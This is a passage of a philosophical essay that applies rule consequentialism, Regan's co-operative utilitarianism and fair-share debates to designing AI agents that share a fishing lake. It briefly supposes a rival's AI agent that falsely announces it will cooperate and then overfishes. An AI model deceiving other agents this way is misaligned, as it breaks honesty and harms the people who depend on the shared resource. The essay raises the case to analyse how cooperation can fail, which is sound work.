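The difficulty is deciding what counts as a disaster. As Smith points out, Hooker reserves the word for large losses of well-being, so the rule doesn't cover partial compliance that does only moderate damage. Robots that block a warehouse corridor for ten minutes don't cause a disaster, but a designer would still want them to respond to one another. Hooker also can't count every net loss as a disaster, because the rule would then always require the best available act, making the rest of the code redundant.

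Hooker's rules also include an exception to discourage free riding. They do not require kindness or self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to show the same in return. This is clear to apply between two people. On the lake, however, the four boats can't withdraw their restraint from the fifth without also withdrawing it from one another, so the exception allows them to abandon restraint while the rule against disasters weighs against doing so.

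### Cooperating with whoever is willing

A follower can count the catches correctly and still go wrong by misjudging who else is following. Suppose four boats take 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth takes 20, which leaves a stock of 80 for the second month. Each of the four knows that the others took 50 tons between them. If it expects them to take 50 again, which is more than half the stock, it will give up under step 4. All four reason this way, and together they empty the lake. Yet they could have kept the stock at 80 by taking 5 tons each.

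Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, studies the simplest version of this problem. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and must decide whether to push it. The total value of the result depends on both choices:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Regan wants a moral theory to pass two tests. First, anyone who follows it does as much good as possible given what the others are doing. Second, if everyone follows it, the group does as much good as possible.

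Act consequentialism passes the test for individuals but not the one for groups. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the result is worth 6, and either of them would reduce it to 0 by pushing alone. Each has therefore done the best they could given the other's choice, though together they could have produced 10. The unconditional rule "push" has the opposite fault. It produces 10 if both follow it, but if Poof does not push, Whiff must still push, and the result is 0 instead of 6.

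An obvious conditional rule is "push if the other does, otherwise don't". Both people comply with it if both push or if neither does, so its value at full compliance is indeterminate, like that of Smith's river code. A designer could remove the ambiguity by giving each person a different instruction. Under one such code, Poof always pushes and Whiff copies Poof. Both comply only if both push, which is worth 10. The reverse code, in which Whiff always pushes and Poof copies Whiff, is just as good.

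Gerald Barnes proposed that an act is right if it conforms to any code that is ideal in this sense. Regan shows that conforming to such a code is not enough. If neither pushes, Whiff has complied with the code in which Whiff copies Poof, and Poof with the code in which Poof copies Whiff. Both codes are ideal, but the result is only 6. Two AI developers could make the same mistake if each trains its agent separately on a universalized score, because both might end up with an agent that waits for the other to act.

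Regan's solution, co-operative utilitarianism, begins with the people involved instead of a list of rules. An agent should be ready to take part in a joint effort, and should find out who else is ready and how everyone else is behaving or is likely to behave. It should then work out the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour, and do its part.

For Whiff, the procedure leads to different actions depending on Poof:

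- If Poof is willing, and each knows this about the other, the group is Whiff and Poof. Its best plan is for both to push, which is worth 10.
- If Poof is unwilling and will not push, Whiff is a group of one. The best plan is not to push, which is worth 6.
- If Poof is unwilling but will push for selfish reasons, Whiff should push too. The result is worth 10, although the two have not cooperated.

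The procedure also solves the problem on the lake. The four willing agents recognize one another, treat only the fifth boat's 20 tons as fixed, and take 5 tons each. If nobody else is willing, an agent does whatever is best given everyone else's behaviour, as an act consequentialist would.

Regan finds an early version of the idea in the work of Roy Harrod, who asked what a conscientious person should do about a useful practice that most people ignore. Harrod's answer was to check whether enough good would follow if only the conscientious people kept it up. This universalizes the policy within the willing group instead of the whole population. If c is the share of agents who are willing, the corresponding penalty for an unconditional policy π is

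λ · H(π, c)

The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory. An agent has to know who is willing before it can decide what to do, but the others' willingness may depend on what they expect it to do. Regan argues at length that the suggestion is consistent.

False beliefs can easily prevent cooperation. Suppose Poof wants the best result but wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish and won't push. Poof then doesn't push either, and the best result Whiff can still bring about is 6. Cooperation requires each person to want the best joint result, understand the situation and know that the others do too. People could, in principle, have endless further beliefs about one another's beliefs. Regan doesn't require them to hold all of these, but they must not hold false ones that mislead them about what is going on.

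Sobel (2010) notes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, in which a person's duties depend on the situation and not on their beliefs about it, which may be mistaken. An AI agent can act only on its beliefs, so a designer has to add a rule for uncertainty. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing is worth 10p on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so pushing is better if p is above 3/8. But p may depend on how likely Poof thinks Whiff is to push.

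Copies of the same model have an advantage because their developer can tell them truthfully that they share a policy. A rival's agent may claim to be willing to comply when it isn't. Suppose the fifth boat announces after the first month that it has reformed. The other four count it as a follower, and with 80 tons in the lake, everyone is supposed to take 8. If the fifth boat takes 20 again, the stock falls to 56 tons. The stock would have stayed at 80 if the four had ignored the announcement.

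### Whether enough conditions turn the rule into "do whatever is best"

David Lyons, who objected that it is unfair to demand restraint when others show none, also argued more generally that theories that judge acts by rules reduce to act consequentialism. If breaking a rule would do more good in some situation, the rule would have better consequences with an exception for that situation, so the best code should include the exception. Once all such exceptions have been added, the rule permits only what would do the most good in each case.

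The charge is largely right about how a single agent responds to others. As Regan observes, the rule "push if the other does, otherwise don't" is act utilitarianism written as a rule. Much the same is true of the lake procedure. Once the other boats' catches are fixed and leave room to fish, a follower takes as much as it can without reducing the stock, as would an agent trying to get the most from the lake in the long run.

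But "do whatever is best given the others' behaviour" does not determine what a whole group will do. Five boats all satisfy it if each takes 10 tons, since any of them would damage the stock by taking more and waste fish by taking less. They also all satisfy it if one takes 50 tons and the other four take nothing. The rule can even allow the worst outcome, an empty lake. If each boat expects the other four to take 25 tons apiece, which would empty the lake whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back.

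A designer still needs universalization to choose among these patterns. Asking what would happen if everyone followed the policy lets the designer rule out the pattern that empties the lake, and choose equal catches if fairness matters. The designer can then give each boat an opening move of taking 10 tons in the first month, and have it respond to the others from the second month on. If all five boats follow this policy, the stock stays at 100 and the policy has a definite value at full adoption. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that GPT-5.2's behaviour resembled most, also starts by cooperating. Such an opening move doesn't help Whiff and Poof if they act only once, because they have no later round to respond in.

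Universalizing the whole procedure can also expose mistakes that no single boat would find by checking its own decision against its own beliefs. If the other boats take 2 tons each, two followers that each believe they are the only one will both take 42 tons and ruin the lake. A designer who tested the procedure with two followers would find the problem immediately.

Rule consequentialists also reply to Lyons that a code with endless exceptions would take a great deal of effort to teach, so the best code for people to accept has to be simpler than act consequentialism. This reply is weaker for AI agents, since adding an exception to a model's instructions takes little effort. The main limits on a conditional policy for machines are what they can observe and how well developers can test the policy.

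### How much of the slack to take up

When some agents don't comply, a conditional policy usually requires more of the others. Liam Murphy objects to this in the case of duties to help. He holds that people need not sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part, even when some don't.

Under that limit, your fair share in Boat is one lifejacket, and nine people drown. Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, thinks Murphy's principle gets this kind of case wrong. Hooker and Fletcher also reject a fair-share limit. Their rules about helping others and preventing disasters limit only a person's total sacrifice, however little anyone else does. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, argues that neither approach adequately answers the objection that consequentialism demands too much.

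On the lake, the burden on each follower depends on how many there are. Suppose the fifth boat takes 20 tons and any of the other four that don't follow the policy take 10. The followers then have to make up for the extra 10 tons between them:

| Number of followers | Catch per follower | Given up by each, compared with 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

A lone follower has to stay in port so that four other boats can keep fishing. A policy without a limit therefore requires the largest sacrifice when few others have adopted it, which gives the remaining users more reason to abandon it.

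Hooker's limit applies to self-sacrifice, but an AI agent that cuts its catch from 10 tons to 7.5 gives up its user's fish. Woodard uses two cases to explain why this difference matters. In the first, you will suffer some pain unless I lie. In the second, I will suffer a greater pain unless I lie. I may be required to lie in the first case but allowed to tell the truth in the second. People have more freedom to accept a loss for the sake of a rule than to impose one on somebody else. By this reasoning, an agent should be more reluctant to impose such a loss on its user than a person would need to be to accept one.

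One could reply that Murphy's limit concerns help, whereas an impact penalty concerns damage. Once the fifth boat takes 20 tons, the other four boats' catches of 10 tons each contribute to destroying the stock, and nobody is entitled to profit from that. The user could answer that taking 10 tons was harmless until somebody else took too much. The disagreement is over whether a fair share stays fixed at 10 tons or shrinks with what the lake can sustain. Where many people depend on the lake, the view that it shrinks seems more plausible, because otherwise every boat could insist on its share until there were no fish left.

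Limiting how far the followers cut their catch to make up for others can also protect them from boats that learn to take first. If the four followers refuse to go below 7.5 tons each, the fifth boat can take at most 20 tons a month without destroying the lake. If they refuse to go below 10, it can take only 10. A boat that plans to keep fishing has a reason to stay within those amounts. A careless boat, or one that intends to leave after a month, has no such reason, and if it takes more, the followers lose the lake by refusing to cut further. A strict fair-share limit therefore works best against agents that calculate carefully and respond to incentives.

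A designer could compromise by setting a ceiling in advance, such as 2.5 tons of extra restraint a month, and having the agent ask its user before going further. Before choosing the agent, users would know how much catch they might give up. If the ceiling were public, rivals would also know how much they could take before the restrained boats stopped making up for it.

### Reasons to take part in a good pattern

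Murphy's limit concerns how much an agent has to do when others do too little. Another question is why an agent should do its part at all when others don't do theirs. Woodard distinguishes two kinds of reasons for an action. Act-based reasons come from features of the action itself, such as its effects. Pattern-based reasons come from the value of a larger pattern that the action would be part of. For example, if two walkers find a badly injured stranger, the best pattern may be for one to stay while the other goes for help. Each then has a pattern-based reason to do their part because of what the two can do together.

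On this account, a universalized penalty reflects pattern-based reasons and an ordinary impact penalty reflects act-based ones. Woodard argues that anyone who believes in pattern-based reasons should also accept act-based reasons, because it would be astonishing if an action's effects never mattered. Even Hooker's rule about disasters concerns what one person can prevent in the actual world, although it looks like part of an ideal pattern. Disasters often threaten because other people have failed to follow that rule.

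Woodard objects that the rule makes the balance between the two kinds of reasons depend only on how much is lost by sticking to the other rules. The pair of cases about lying shows that it also matters who bears the loss, and it may matter whether they agreed to bear it or deserve to. The loss from following a rule is also what provides the act-based reason to break it, so it can't be a neutral measure of which reason should win. Similarly, it would be odd for someone who valued both pleasure and excellence to settle every conflict between the two by how much pleasure was at stake.

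A designer might try to combine the two kinds of reasons with a fixed weight w between 0 and 1, where â is the likely adoption share:

λ · [w · H(π, 1) + (1 − w) · H(π, â)]

If Woodard is right, no fixed w is correct in every case, and neither is one that changes only with the size of the harm. But the account is weakest here for anyone who wants to implement it, because it replaces a simple rule with a "messier" balance of several factors and gives no method for weighing them. The underlying idea is also open to doubt. If three boats have already doomed the lake, it is hard to see why the other two should give up fish for the sake of a pattern that will never exist, and Woodard acknowledges that some people will find such reasons hard to believe in.

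A recent theory combines act and rule consequentialism in how it values outcomes. An act is right if no alternative has a better outcome from the agent's own point of view. An outcome's value includes everyone's well-being, plus extra value if the agent acted from a virtue. The ideal code helps to determine which traits are virtues, since a virtue must do good in a society where others share it. A virtue must also be desirable in actual circumstances.

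The hybrid theory can match most people's judgements about the earlier cases. In Boat, saving nine more people outweighs the value of having done exactly your share, so you should keep throwing lifejackets. In Transplant, the value of treating the orphan justly can outweigh the value of saving more lives, so the surgeon should not operate.

However, the theory does not specify how much acting from a virtue is worth. It becomes act consequentialism if that value is almost zero and rule consequentialism if it is very large. In the earlier cases, the value has to exceed a net gain of four lives in Transplant but be less than nine in Boat. A value of six lives would fit both, but then the surgeon should operate if one orphan's organs could save twenty patients, which most people would still condemn. Different virtues could have different weights, but then somebody would have to choose each weight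 to fit the verdict that already seemed right.

A designer who gave an agent a bonus for following the rule would have the same problem. When the other four boats take 2 tons each, a bonus worth less than 32 tons of fish would not stop the fifth boat from taking 42 tons. A larger bonus would keep it at 10 tons even if the agent knew for certain that the extra catch was safe.
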